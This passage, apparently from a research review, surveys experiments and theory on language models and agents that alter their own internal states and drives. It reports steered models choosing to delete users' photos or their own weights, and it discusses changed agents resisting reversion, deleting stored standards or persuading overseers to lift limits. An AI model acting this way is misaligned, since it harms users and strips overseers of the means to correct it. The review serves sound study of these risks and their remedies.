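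The model was told only that researchers were applying an "adjustment", and it wrote two replies with the adjustment applied. In the eight rounds that followed, it could call one tool to apply the adjustment to its next reply and another to clear it. From the second round on, the adjustment was on by default.

OLMo-2-32B cleared negative steering on about 35% of turns at the full dose and about 21% at half that dose. It cleared positive steering on only 4–5% of turns and steering in random directions on about 7%, so it was not just removing anything unusual. In one conversation, it wrote that as an AI it had no personal experiences, and cleared the negative steering in the same turn.

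The model did not seek positive steering to the same extent. In the first round, with nothing imposed, it applied the adjustment in 13.5% of conversations if it had previously experienced full positive steering and in 10% if it had experienced none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A hedonistic agent would have turned the positive steering up, as would a rat with a lever. But unlike a rat's brain, a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so a good result can't strengthen the habit of calling a tool.

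These two rates also reflect different standards. The model was unsteered when it decided whether to apply the adjustment in the first round, but it was already under the adjustment's influence when it decided whether to clear it. The 35% rate measures what the altered model did about its own state, so we can't infer from it whether the unaltered model would have given up anything beforehand to avoid that state.

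#### Choices that depend on hidden activity

OLMo-2-32B might have cleared the negative steering only in response to the gloomy text of its own replies. Berg and Kaiser's main experiment rules out this kind of explanation, but for a simpler choice. A model first writes, without steering, six passages about each of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. The researchers run the finished text through the model again, steering it only on the passages about one zone. They then switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it will continue in.

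The text is identical whatever the dose, so the steering can influence the choice only through the KV cache. This is where a model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, which it uses when it processes later ones. Berg and Kaiser measure the model's preference as

margin = ln P(steered zone) − ln P(other zone)

and subtract the margin for the same text without steering. If steering changed the probabilities from 50% each to 60% and 40%, for instance, the effect would be ln 1.5, or 0.41.

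In OLMo-2-32B, the margin rose steadily with the dose, from negative to positive, and random directions had much smaller effects. The effect was robust in five of the seven models tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B. It reversed when the models were asked which zone to avoid, so they were not just naming whichever zone the steering had made more prominent.

This doesn't show that a model treats the steered state as its own. In a version where the passages described visits by someone called Maya, steering them influenced the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about its own visits, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in the three models tested. The models also predicted that Sam, who had visited neither zone, would choose the positively steered one. The steering seems to have given the zone a value for anyone who might choose it.

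#### When in training the effect appears

Berg and Kaiser repeated the experiment on OLMo-2-32B at four stages of training. The effect was nearly absent in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It was still small after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely.

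The vector hardly changed from one stage to the next. The base model could already represent the difference between pleasant and unpleasant passages, and DPO seems to have connected this representation to the model's choices. Berg and Kaiser compare the process to reinforcement in animals, but acknowledge that their results don't show whether the model experiences anything.

### Buttons that promise relief

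In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) also imposed a negative state on models, but found no sign that the models tried to escape it. They built a narrower vector by comparing sentences about pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure, with sentences about fear, anger, bad events, harmless sensations and neutral facts. They found such a vector in all 25 open models they examined. For the main behavioural tests, they used three Qwen 2.5 models, after fine-tuning the models to stop automatically denying that they have feelings.

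The steered model had to choose between two buttons. One might be described as relieving its pain but deleting all of the user's files, while the other flipped a switch connected to nothing. Pressing the relief button turned the steering off in half of the steered trials and left it on in the other half. The model received the reply "Done" in both cases.

Without steering, the two larger models almost never chose a harmful button first (0–4% of trials). When steered with the pain vector, they did so in 25–71% of trials, depending on the model and the harm. They pressed the same button again in 88–97% of trials if it was fake but in 24–72% if it had worked, much as an animal stops taking a painkiller once it works.

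A random vector produced nearly the same pattern, so the resemblance is misleading. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the gap between the fake and the working button was 58 points with the pain vector and 52 with a random one. The model was responding to whether the steering was still on, regardless of what the steering represented.

Other results are also evidence against relief as the motive. When relief had no drawback, the steered model chose it less often than the unsteered one did (56% against 86%). The model was also more likely to choose a button that deleted the user's poems and photos of their children when the button came without a promise of relief (75%) than with one (55%). The table shows how often the 32-billion-parameter model chose actions that didn't promise relief.

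| Choice | No steering | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| End the conversation, or continue it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% | 4% |

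Tagliabue and colleagues conclude that the pain vector disrupts the model's avoidance of harm more than it makes the model try to escape. The steered model answered factual questions as accurately as before, so it had not become generally incompetent. It also didn't lie to the user or end the conversation much more often, although ending the conversation would have been a way to escape.

The steered model did not consistently prefer harm either. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the unsteered model always called the harmless one better. The steered model named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts. Because these answers contradict each other, they don't form a new standard by which its choices could count as good.

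These effects depend heavily on the dose. At half the dose, most choices were close to those of the unsteered model, and at one and a half times the dose, they depended on which button came first. Without steering, the model never chose the photo-deleting button in 560 trials that followed conversations in which a user insulted, dismissed or manipulated it. Such conversations activate the pain direction, but evidently not enough to change this choice.

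OLMo-2-32B cleared Berg and Kaiser's negative steering, while the Qwen models ignored free relief. Differences between the models probably don't fully explain this, because Tagliabue and colleagues found no relief-seeking in OLMo-2-32B either. They suggest that the two studies' vectors may correspond to two reactions to pain in animals, active escape and passive despair. Their pain vector makes models write about worthlessness and failure, which fits passive despair, but nobody has tested this directly.

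### Whether a model can tell that its state has changed

An agent that adjusts its own settings needs a way to find out what they are. Black and Bloom tested whether a model could do this by hiding a vector's name and asking the model to identify it from ten options. They steered the model only on earlier parts of the conversation, which they had written themselves, so the model couldn't guess from its own altered writing. As a control, they asked the same question after erasing the steering from the KV cache.

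With the cache erased, the models did about as well as chance (10%). With the cache intact, Qwen3-32B gave the right answer up to 14.3 percentage points more probability, and Qwen3-8B up to 8.2 points more. A short essay arguing that models can introspect accounted for 4.5 points of the larger model's advantage. The models therefore had some information about the steering, but they would still have been wrong most of the time. Results varied widely between vectors, and neither model could recognise "goblins".

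In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) distinguish noticing a change from identifying it. They told two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, that a researcher might inject a "thought", and then injected one of 821 concepts. With injection at the most favourable layer, Qwen detected it in 54% of coherent answers and Llama in 32%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. But Qwen named the right concept in at most 14% of answers, and Llama in at most 13%. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it was "apple" three quarters of the time.

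Some of the detections may reflect a tendency to say yes. At one of the settings where Qwen detected injections best, it also agreed 29% of the time that it could feel itself having hands. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that, beyond this tendency, the models can detect that something is unusual but mostly guess what it is. An agent with this ability might notice that someone had altered its drives without knowing which drive had changed or in which direction.

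#### Injected pain that models don't report

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, tested whether models can report the pain vector of Tagliabue and colleagues. Ferrara steered three models while they answered ordinary questions, then asked them whether anything had changed. The models could answer pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing. In a control condition, Ferrara removed the steering but left each model's altered answers in view.

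Qwen2.5-32B did not name the injected pain in any of 2,880 trials. The smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, named it in only one of 36 combinations of model, wording and dose. In that combination, Llama named it in 4 of 120 trials, compared with 3 of 120 when it had only the text.

A simple classifier that read the models' activations just before the report could tell pain from sadness with 98–100% accuracy, so the information was available inside the models. After Ferrara trained the models to report the injected state, the smaller models did so correctly on every new task, and the larger on almost every one. This skill hardly extended to states outside the training. The pain vector still affected behaviour. When offered a choice between deleting the user's photos and turning on a lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photos in 80–83% of trials under the pain vector and 16–29% under the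 sadness vector.

The models did little better when Ferrara left the steering on while they answered, at about the dose that Tagliabue and colleagues used. None of them named pain in more than 1.9% of trials. At a higher dose, Llama named pain in 38% of its reports about itself, but also in 38% of its descriptions of a neutral passage by someone else, so the steering was making it write about pain whatever the question was.

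Ferrara's findings seem to conflict with Black and Bloom's, whose models could sometimes recognise a vector. Black and Bloom did not offer "nothing" as an answer, but that may not explain the difference. Even when Ferrara left that option out, the models did not report pain or sadness beyond what the text revealed. The kind of state may matter more. Joy, calm and topics such as music left small traces in Ferrara's tests, and Black and Bloom's models recognised positive vectors more easily than negative ones. In Qwen3-8B, an intact cache gave an advantage of 14 points for positive vectors and 5 for negative ones.

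#### Ratings and spontaneous corrections

Another problem with asking a model to rate its state numerically is that the question changes the model's activity. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) followed eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters through ten-turn conversations. At each turn, they measured how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the model's activity appeared, and separately asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9.

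Where a rating was clearly related to the activity before the question, that activity explained on average only 2% of the variation in the ratings. Activity after the question explained 13.6% in the corresponding cases. The question shifted the measured activity by about three standard deviations, and an unrelated question about the length of the last answer shifted it just as much. A developer who used these ratings to adjust a model's state would mostly be responding to the state the question produced. The ratings did not become more informative in larger models.

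Models sometimes react to steering without being asked to. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models towards irrelevant subjects while the models answered practical questions. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. It interrupted itself and improved its answer in 3.8% of trials, while the steering was still on. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%.

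A model can make these corrections from the text alone, without access to its hidden activity. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the beginning of an irrelevant answer, it corrected itself in 7–13.5% of trials, more often than the steered model in the same comparison. But once back on topic, the steered model stayed there better than the preceding relevant text could fully explain, so some internal process may also have resisted the steering. Telling Llama to stop whenever it noticed itself going off topic raised the rate of successful corrections from 3.8% to 14.8%.

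### Guessing the sampling temperature

Steering changes activity inside the network, but the sampling temperature applies only afterwards, when the system picks each token. The network receives no direct information about the temperature, so any clue to it has to come from the tokens already picked.

In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini models to judge whether their temperature was high or low. In one version, the model wrote a short sentence about elephants and based its judgement on that. The model was sometimes right, which Comșa and Shanahan count as a minimal form of introspection. Their definition requires only that the report is accurate and that the internal state helped cause it. A correct temperature report qualifies because temperature affects the text, which in turn affects the report. They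 don't count a model's account of its "creative process", which in one case included reading a poem aloud several times, something the model couldn't do.

Tokens can carry a lot of information about temperature. Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between two tokens whose scores differ by 2. It picks the less likely one 1.8% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and 21% of the time at 1.5. Picking that token twice in ten choices is therefore about 24 times as probable at the higher temperature. But anyone who knew the scores could make the same calculation, so a model doesn't need special access to its own states to do it.

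In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) object that someone who reads a thermometer and concludes that they have a fever has not introspected. They propose that introspection must give a model more reliable information about itself than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less.

They also found that models are bad at guessing their own temperature. They asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write a factual, ordinary or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual setting. Overall, their guesses were no more accurate than chance, or than the guesses other models made from the same sentence.

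These models estimated temperature from the style of the text, so a model correcting its own temperature could easily make it worse. If a user had asked for something wild, the model might take the wild text as a sign of high temperature and lower a setting that was already low. The networks that learned to set temperature for each token avoid this problem because they don't need the previous setting.

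### Choosing one's own bets and goals

A model can also control how it acts without access to its activations. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) let six models set their own bets and goals in games where players lose money on average. They use "addiction-like" to mean a pattern of behaviour that clinicians look for in gamblers, such as chasing losses, and do not claim that the models have cravings.

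In the first game, a slot machine paid three times the bet 30% of the time, so each dollar bet returned 90 cents on average. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. When every bet was $10, they went bankrupt in 0–3.1% of games. When they could bet anything from $5 to $100, every model went bankrupt more often, in 5–72% of games.

Larger bets only partly explain the bankruptcies. Lee and colleagues also compared how models did when they had to bet a fixed amount and when they could bet anything up to that amount. Averaged over three models, the bankruptcy rate was higher with a choice at every limit, by 7 to 45 percentage points. One of the models, GPT-4o-mini, usually bet only $15 to $20 even when the limit was $70, but it kept playing for 17 to 20 rounds.

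A further experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B one freedom at a time.

| What the model could choose | Games ending in bankruptcy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (every bet was $70) | 2% |
| One bet of up to $70, which it then had to keep | 5% |
| A new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| A new bet of up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

The increase came almost entirely from letting the model choose again after seeing the result. It usually stopped after its first loss when the bet was fixed, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the bet. Part of the effect may come from the decision to start playing, because in a similar comparison most games with a fixed bet ended before the model bet anything.

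Lee and colleagues also made a steering vector from the difference in a model's internal activity between rounds in which it bet a lot and rounds in which it bet little. Adding this vector changed how much both open models bet, with a clearer effect in Gemma-2-9B than in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers controlled the vector, so the test doesn't show whether a model would have used it to restrain itself.

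Models also went bankrupt more often when they could set their own profit target. In the second game, they chose each round between leaving safely and three gambles that all lost money on average. They went bankrupt in about 19% of games without a target of their own and about 36% with one. Telling them to maximise their reward made no difference.

Language models that were asked to set a target for when to stop gambling often raised it as they played. By the broader of two measures, they did so in nearly half of the games, compared with 11–17% when nobody had asked them to set a target. Counting only targets that the models stated outright, they did so in 25–37% of games when asked to set one and almost none otherwise. Models with a target also chose the riskiest gamble more often, although it lost the same amount on average as the safest one.

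## How small changes to drives add up

In the gambling experiments, language models often raised their own targets one round at a time. An agent that alters its drives can drift in the same way. Each change may be an improvement by the agent's current standard, but it also shifts the standard the agent uses to judge the next change. After enough changes, the agent can end up with drives it would have refused to adopt in a single step.

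### Gandhi and the pills

Scott Alexander (2012) illustrates this with a thought experiment in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. But suppose he is offered $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill. He would still be very unlikely to hurt anyone, and he could give the money to charity, so he takes the pill.

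Now he gets the same offer again and again. The original Gandhi might want to take five pills and then stop, because he is sure he would still live by his ideals with 95% of his pacifism. But the 95% Gandhi decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares slightly less about pacifism and would be comfortable at 90%. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself five points less pacifist, he keeps taking pills until he is killing people in the streets of Delhi.

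Gandhi could avoid this by refusing the first pill, but he would give up $1 million to prevent an almost harmless change. Alexander suggests choosing a stopping point in advance and making it binding. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or use a commitment device, such as giving his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. The commitment has to hold after the fifth pill, when Gandhi is at 95% and would rather set a new limit at 90%.

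Any such limit is somewhat arbitrary, since there is little difference between 95% and 94%. Alexander therefore recommends choosing a point that stands out, known as a Schelling point. His other example is a man playing a computer game who wants to be in bed by midnight. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth it, and at 12:10, another ten do too. If midnight is the only stopping point he expects to respect, his real choice then is between going to bed and probably playing all night.

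### The price of each step

The two-action agent can go wrong in the same way. Its task is initially worth 2 and exploring is worth 1, and it chooses between them by softmax with β = 1. Suppose someone offers it a permanent bonus on every step for raising its curiosity weight by 0.5, then makes more offers like it. The agent values the bonus equally whatever its weights are. The table shows how much the agent loses per step from each increase.

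| Change in curiosity weight | Cost by its standard at the time | Cost by its original standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 to 3 | −0.05 (a gain) | 0.11 |

Bonuses of 0.12, 0.07 and 0.01 are enough to get the agent to make the first three increases in its curiosity, and it makes the fourth without a bonus. The bonuses total 0.20 per step, but the agent has lost 0.46 by its original standard. It would have refused 0.20 to make the whole change at once. Gandhi requires $1 million for every pill, but this agent accepts smaller and smaller bonuses, because the more curious it becomes, the less it minds becoming more curious. Once it values exploring more than the task, it gains from exaggerating its curiosity to compensate for its noisy choices.

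An agent that foresaw the whole series would turn down the first offer, which brings a net gain of only 0.01, unless it could make sure it would stop there. The drift therefore happens only if the agent doesn't look far enough ahead, or if it accepts the first offer wrongly believing that it will refuse the later ones.

### Why the agent declines to change back

An agent can get stuck with a changed drive even if nobody tempts it. Doubling the task weight helped the noisy agent while exploring was worth 1. Suppose the value of exploring then rises to 3, which makes it better than the task by the original standard.

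| | Keep the doubled task weight | Revert to the original weights |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the task | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Average score by the original standard | 2.27 | 2.73 |
| Average score by the new standard | 3.73 | 3.27 |

The agent would do better by its original standard if it reverted. But it now values the task at 4, so it expects to lose 0.46 per step by reverting, and declines. An agent that had never changed would also decline to double its task weight now, because it would lose 0.46 per step by its own standard. Each agent prefers to keep its current weight, and which one exists depends only on what happened earlier.

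Reverting is better by the original standard whenever exploring yields more than 2, but the changed agent won't revert until exploring yields more than 4. If the agent had doubled its task weight a second time, it would have gained a little more while exploring yielded 1, but it wouldn't revert until exploring yielded more than 8.

The agent could have avoided this by doubling both weights, which would have left its ranking of choices unchanged. It would have gained 0.15 per step instead of 0.22 while exploring yielded 1, and it would score 2.88 now that exploring yields 3. However, doubling both weights helps only with noise.

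### How fast a limited agent can deteriorate

The preservation theorems assume an agent that always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked how much an agent can lose if it falls slightly short. They considered four limitations:

- The agent makes choices that are worth up to ε less than the best available.
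- Its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step.
- Its beliefs about what will happen next are wrong by up to ε.
- Its discount factor is too low.

Only imperfect choice lets the loss grow over time. If utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, the expected loss from step t onwards can be as large as

ε/γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any agent can obtain. The proof is short. A loss of δ that begins at step t counts as only γ^(t−1) × δ from the point of view of the first step. The agent's first choice, which includes the choice of its successor, can cost it at most ε from that point of view. So δ can be as large as ε/γ^(t−1).

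If ε is 0.1% of the maximum, the bound allows the agent to lose everything after 10 steps at γ = 0.5, 66 steps at γ = 0.9, and 688 steps at γ = 0.99. Tětek and colleagues show that the bound is nearly exact, since an agent can lose at least γ times the amount the bound allows.

The damage comes so late that almost nothing has gone wrong by the agent's own discounted standard. It still matters to anyone who cares about the later period for its own sake, such as a designer who chose a low discount factor γ only because planning far ahead takes too much computation.

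An agent with one of the other three limitations loses no more than it would if it couldn't modify itself. For example, with γ = 0.9, an agent whose utility function is wrong by 0.01 loses at most 0.2 out of a possible 10, however long it runs. It still chooses perfectly according to its nearly correct utility function, so it never adopts a successor that would do worse by that function.

These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues stress that not every such agent will do this badly. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, that the changes have no direct effect on its environment or its utility, and that nobody steps in to correct it. They also cap the size of the errors, and expect a model with random errors could give quite different results. Still, the softmax agent has the first limitation. The noise in its choices gives it a reason to alter its drives,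 but also means that its later versions may be worse than the original.

### Losing the ability to learn

A series of changes can also damage an agent's ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility-learning tension" between an agent's reasons for approving a change and the conditions that make learning possible.

In one example, an agent learns to label points on a line as positive or negative by fitting a polynomial, a formula such as a + bx + cx², and using its sign as the label. The highest power in the formula is its degree. The agent increases the degree by one whenever doing so would raise its utility, for instance by fitting its data better. With ten data points, a polynomial of degree 9 can match any set of labels, including random ones. The agent then labels all its data correctly, but this is no evidence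 that it will label new points correctly.

Statisticians measure this flexibility by VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of rules can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d it is d + 1. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying agent keeps its guarantee of learning if and only if a finite K exists such that

VC dimension of all the rules it could ever reach, taken together ≤ K

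The guarantee is that some fixed number of examples will be enough to get close to the best available rule, with high probability, wherever the examples come from. With m examples, an agent of capacity K can fall short of that rule by an amount roughly proportional to √(K/m), so an agent with four times the capacity needs about four times the data to get equally close.

The families have to be taken together, because checking each new one separately would miss the problem. A family that contains only one rule has a VC dimension of 0, since it can't label even one point both ways. But an agent that can move among enough such families could eventually fit any data.

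Changing a learning rate or a temperature usually leaves the family of rules unchanged. An agent that only adjusts the weights of two existing drives should also stay within a small family of rules, but one that can keep inventing new kinds of reward may not.

Learning can still succeed under the theorem when capacity grows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks often do far better than such worst-case guarantees suggest. They also assume that the examples are independent and come from a source that never changes, whereas an agent's own actions often affect what it sees.

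In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) study agents that remain competent but stop responding to correction. They trained one simple classifier up to a fixed limit and another well past it. Accuracy was almost the same (91.7% and 91.5%), but the gap between loss on new data and loss on training data rose from 0.030 to 0.058. The same small set of corrections then improved accuracy by 0.50 points in the first classifier and 0.44 in the second. This is weak evidence that the extra training made the classifier less responsive to correction, because the uncertainty in each figure was 0.3 to 0.4 points.

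### Comparing the remedies

The table compares five remedies for the agent that can double its task weight. Scores are averages per step, measured by the agent's original standard.

| Remedy | Exploring pays 1 | Exploring comes to pay 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 1.73 | 2.73 |
| Changes allowed, no remedy | 1.95 | 2.27 |
| Stored copy of the original standard | 1.95 | 2.73 |
| Outer objective that counts only tasks | 1.95 | 2.27 |
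| Task weight limited to 1.5 | 1.88 | 2.50 |
| Automatic return to the original weight | 1.95 | 2.27, then 2.73 |
| Delay before each change | 1.73, then 1.95 | 2.27 |

#### A stored copy of the original standard

The agent can judge changes by a saved copy of its original weights and use its working weights only to guide its behaviour. It then doubles its task weight when that helps and reverts when it doesn't. In Tětek and colleagues' model, reapplying the original utility function at every step, without discounting back to the start, would also stop the loss from growing.

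The weakness of keeping a stored copy of the original standard is that the standard may be wrong. The copy blocks every real improvement in what the agent values. Everitt and colleagues expect an agent that judges by its present goals to resist correction for the same reason.

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, found that keeping an agent's values fixed can help or hurt. Their agents, which ran on Claude Opus 5, repeatedly improved a program for a geometry problem from a programming contest. Each agent had a short statement of values, such as a preference for bold changes or for proven methods. In some runs the statement stayed fixed, and in others the agent could revise it.

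| Initial values | Score with fixed values | Score with revisable values |
|---|---|---|
| Bold changes | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Proven methods | 511,544 | 536,851 |

Fixing the values preserved the better statement but also prevented agents from revising the worse one. Across all six versions of the statement, including one with irrelevant text and one that gave the agent no values, the average score was about 548,000 with fixed values and 546,000 with revisable ones. Drift was therefore not harmful overall, at least on this problem and over 15 rounds of work. The values were also only instructions about how to work, and the agents always had the contest score to guide them.

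#### An outer objective

The methods that tune reward weights and curiosity rely on an outer objective that stays fixed when the agent's drives change. But the agent can come to neglect whatever the objective leaves out. With the doubled weight, the two-action agent does the task 73% of the time instead of 27%, so an objective that counts only tasks scores the change as a success even when exploring has become more valuable. Such an objective blocks any improvement it doesn't measure, and it can also block improvements that take time to appear if it scores each change too soon.

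#### Limits on how far a setting may move

Gandhi's stopping point is a limit of this kind. It has to apply to the total distance from the starting point, because a limit on each step would allow every 1% pill. Separate limits on different settings may not be enough either. If an agent may double both its weights and β, it can make the difference between two actions count four times as much.

A limit on a drive's weight reduces the benefit of good changes as well as the harm from bad ones. Limiting the task weight to 1.5 reduces the harm from 0.46 to 0.23 per step when exploring yields 3, but it also reduces the benefit from 0.22 to 0.15 when exploring yields 1.

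Under Wang and colleagues' "Two-Gate" rule, an agent may adopt a change only if the new family of rules stays within a preset capacity limit and the change reduces error on separate test data by a sufficient margin. Suppose each measured error rate could be off by up to 3 percentage points in either direction, and each change must bring a true improvement of at least 2 points. The measured improvement then has to be at least 2 × 3 + 2 = 8 points. If the agent's error starts at 30% and the lowest possible error is 10%, it can make at most ten such changes. The rule blocks many real improvements that are too small to confirm with the available data.

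#### Automatic return to a default

If the task weight periodically resets to 1, the agent uses its original drives to decide each time whether to double it again. Once exploring yields a reward of 3, it leaves the weight at 1. But useful changes also lapse, so the agent has to keep renewing them.

Resetting one part of an agent may leave its other parts changed. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave a language model a description of itself as careful, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive answers. The model also built up memories of users who preferred speed and confidence. Another model rated the decisiveness of its answers at 2.0 with the careful description and no memories, and at 7.0 with the decisive description and the memories. When Tallam restored the careful description but kept the memories, the rating fell only to 5.4, so about two thirds of the change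 remained.

This small experiment used one model and five test tasks. It also had no control condition in which the model built up the same memories under its original description. Some of the remaining change may therefore be ordinary learning about what users want, which a full reset would have erased.

#### Delay before a change takes effect

A delay helps when the wish for a change is brief. If the man playing the computer game had to decide an hour ahead whether to play past midnight, he would probably choose to go to bed. A delay doesn't help Gandhi much, because after a week he still wants the next pill. At one pill a week, he would lose his pacifism in just under two years, although his friends would have more time to intervene.

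Delay also postpones urgent improvements. If exploring starts to yield 3 and the agent has to wait ten steps before it can revert, it loses 4.6 by its original standard during the wait.

#### Keeping the remedy in place

An agent that has changed may want to remove whatever would change it back. By its new standard, the agent with the doubled task weight would give up as much as 0.46 per step to prevent a reset. It would have a similar reason to delete the stored copy of its original weights or to raise its own limit. Wang and colleagues point out that their rule offers no guarantee if the agent can weaken it. They suggest making the rule unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or allowing only changes that preserve the same capacity limit. Gandhi's friend enforces the limit from outside, which works only if the 95% Gandhi can't persuade the friend to lift it.
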